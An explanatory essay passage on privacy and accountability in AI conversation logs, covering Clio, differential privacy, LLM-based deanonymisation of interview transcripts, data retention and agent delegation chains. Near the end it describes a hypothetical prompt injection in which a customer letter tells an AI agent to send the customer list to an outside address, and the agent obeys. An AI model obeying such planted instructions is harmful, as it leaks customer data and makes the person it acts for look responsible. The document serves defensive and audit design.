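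Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81. A person who spent a minute on each would need 1,667 hours. The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known subjects, and it categorised 94% of them correctly. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

Clio can also find abuse that nobody would notice by reading one chat at a time. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. Clio is poor at finding a single dangerous user. Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats about gun violence would probably have fallen below the minimum group size or gone unnoticed in a larger group about fiction.

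When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can link the results to accounts. An employer that bought a similar tool to count conversations could use it to list suspects by changing the settings, so changes to the settings need to be logged too.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions but saw only the groups and totals. Stanford's team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

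The teams could not read the conversations, so they could not easily tell when Claude had misjudged one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. A manager who asked such a tool what each employee had done badly would get a complaint about every employee, including those who had done nothing wrong.

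### Small groups and planted chats

Readers can sometimes get around a minimum group size by subtraction. If a report on 100 conversations rates 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, and omits the last category because it is too small, readers can infer that the remaining conversation was rated high. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. In a company department it often would, because colleagues know who was frustrated that week.

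Anthropic asked a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to attack the data from the pilot. In two weeks the team could not identify any user. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. Their hypothetical attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and plants misleading chats among those Clio analyses. In a test with invented medical conversations, the attacker could learn the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases.

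Anthropic considers such planting possible but the effort far out of proportion to the reward, because it samples from a huge number of chats and announces the period a study covers only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues answer that opening the tool to outside researchers gives more people both a motive to plant chats and knowledge of a study's design. They also found fewer vulnerable chats as the total number grew, which supports Anthropic's view for a service with millions of users. A company that ran the same tool on the chats of 300 staff would have much less protection, because any of them could plant chats.

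### Adding noise to counts

Clio's protections rest on tests, and a cleverer attack may always get past them. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit instead. Its basic idea is to add a random amount to each count, so that the published figure would look much the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the standard definition. In words:

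P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record) + δ

Here P is a probability, ε (epsilon) limits how much your record can change it, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for rare failures. Suppose δ is zero and a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the clerk asked the chatbot about whistleblowing. A published count can raise that estimate to at most 73% if ε = 1, or about 52% if ε = 0.1.

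The usual way to achieve this for a simple count is to add a random number whose typical size is 1/ε, or about 10 when ε = 0.1. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 60,000 but would make a count of six useless. Noise therefore works well for a supplier with millions of users but badly for a team leader with eight staff, although the eight staff need the protection more.

The limit also weakens with repetition. Ten reports at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, which raises the limit to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, too high to protect anyone. A manager who runs a new report every Monday could eventually average the noise away. Since the definition covers one record, such as a single conversation, a person who has 50 conversations gets much less protection unless the system counts each person once.

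Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply a formal privacy guarantee to Clio because it produces written summaries. Google's similar system, Urania, has a formal guarantee. Chen and colleagues' system releases an artificial table that preserves the statistics of the real chats. The system answered factual questions about a public set of chats an average of 12.7 percentage points more accurately than earlier private systems, but it still struggled with questions about long conversations that change subject.

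### Identifying people from their words

Removing names from the text itself protects people much less. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. The next day Tianshi Li, a privacy researcher, notified Anthropic of a problem. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that, of 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, ordinary language models with web search matched six to specific scientific works. Some of the works were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

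Participants had talked about using AI in ways that might break their institutions' rules, and some had criticised colleagues. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the interviewer had told some participants that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

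In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) then examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They cite another group that identified 9 of 33 scientists. Nobody knows how many matches were missed, because the dataset has no list of correct names. Wen and Li therefore wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly online. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. When the researchers blacked out the names of people, places and organisations in interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still named the right person in 85% of cases.

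People with a public profile are easier to find than most office workers, so the second experiment probably overstates what a stranger could do with a company's chat logs. But a colleague could often identify people in the logs without a web search. The 3.4% is a minimum that will rise as models improve and more of the participants' work is published.

Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy. That might suit a research dataset, but an investigator using an audit log would no longer know which facts were real.

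### Keeping no log

When a supplier grants a customer zero data retention, there are no records to leak, subpoena or misread, but the supplier also loses its means of finding abuse. Clio leaves these customers out, so a spam network that used such an account would not appear in its groups.

Providers also usually keep some data under zero-retention agreements. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If it accused a customer based on those results, the text that was classified would be unavailable unless the customer had kept its own copy.

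From 9 June 2026, according to its help pages, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days on every platform that offered them, including other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and that Anthropic logs staff access to the data and does not train models on it. Private users saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Amazon said in an announcement, quoted on the forum site Hacker News, that keeping the data for a limited time lets Anthropic see patterns of misuse that a single exchange does not reveal.

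This is also the argument for Clio's safety runs, and the spam network supports it. Companies with confidential data still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from the rule because of these objections, and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Some organisations can now use Anthropic's Fable models with zero data retention, but 30 days remains the default. Under a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, such customers would keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

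Moving the log to the customer protects the customer's secrets from Anthropic, but it also leaves the customer holding any evidence against itself, as the Pentagon does with Claude. A company has good reason to check its log and share what it finds if a thief misuses its account, but not if the company itself is misusing the model. Employees also lose a protection, because their employer would hold the only copy of what they typed.

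#### Confidential computing

Customers normally can't check whether a supplier keeps its promise of zero data retention. Confidential computing uses hardware to enforce part of that promise. It processes data in a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, where the machine's own administrators cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. In a check called remote attestation, the customer's computer compares that hash with the hash of the supplier's published version before sending a prompt, and sends nothing if they differ.

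Such a chip could also answer the prompt, check for abuse, delete the text and release only an alert or a noisy count. Chen and colleagues report that Google has combined these methods to analyse text, using a language model to sort data inside the protected area and adding noise to the totals that leave it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation to strengthen logs as well, so that an outsider could confirm that every action an agent took through a particular gateway had to pass through the recorder. They have not built this yet, and they warn that a stolen signing key or a hardware leak could still defeat it.

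To let users check exactly what triggers an alert, the supplier would have to publish the code that looks for abuse, and spammers could then test their prompts against it. The supplier could instead let an independent auditor inspect the code and publish only its hash. Users would have to trust the auditor, but they could confirm that the supplier was running the version the auditor had approved.

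### Whom an agent acts for

AI agents make it harder to tell who was behind an action, because the account that opens a file or sends an email may belong to software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces each action through a chain from the person who asked for it to the tool that carried it out. If the insurance clerk asks an agent to write to 200 customers about their renewals, for example, the chain for each message runs from the clerk to the tool that sent it.

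| Link in the chain | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Person | j.lind, claims department |
| Organisation that runs the agent | Rule: agents may email customers but may not export lists |
| Main agent | Letters agent, session 88, acting for j.lind |
| Helper agent | Address finder, started by session 88, may read 200 addresses |
| Tool | Customer database, 200 records read |

If every agent in the company shares one account, the database's log shows only that the account read 200 records. An investigator would have to guess whether the clerk or one of 50 colleagues was responsible. According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented systems can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person challenge it afterwards.

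Engineers favour "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which an agent identifies itself as an agent and carries proof of who authorised it and for what. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe this in a guide to managing the risks of agents, part of an international effort to agree on AI safety priorities. Part of this is already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that a site can tell them from an impostor's. The signature identifies the agent, but the site would still need the delegation record to learn whose instructions the agent was following.

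Helper agents may exist for only a few seconds, so permanent accounts for them are impractical. Bindschaedler and colleagues link each helper's log entry to the entry of the agent that started it. The helper's entry includes the earlier entry's hash and the limits of the authority the agent passed on. In a test log, a search for the word "delegation" returned 13 entries, one of which answered the investigator's question. A search of the structured fields returned only that entry. An agent may also keep working after its user has gone home, and Bengio and colleagues say organisations need a rule on whether its permission expires, passes to someone else or needs renewal.

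A complete chain can still point to the wrong person. Suppose one of the 200 customers has hidden an instruction in a letter, telling any AI that reads it to send the customer list to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The log would correctly show that an agent acting for j.lind sent the list. To clear the clerk, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read. Bindschaedler and colleagues include hashes of those sources in each entry, so the investigator could match the hash to the letter and find the instruction.

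The agent's reasoning, which many models write out as they work, might help the clerk too. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out, arguing that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy concerns and that suppliers may forbid customers to record it. In this case the reasoning might show where the agent decided to follow the letter. In another case it might include the agent's guess that the clerk was preparing a complaint to the regulator, and a manager with access to the log could mistake that guess for a fact.
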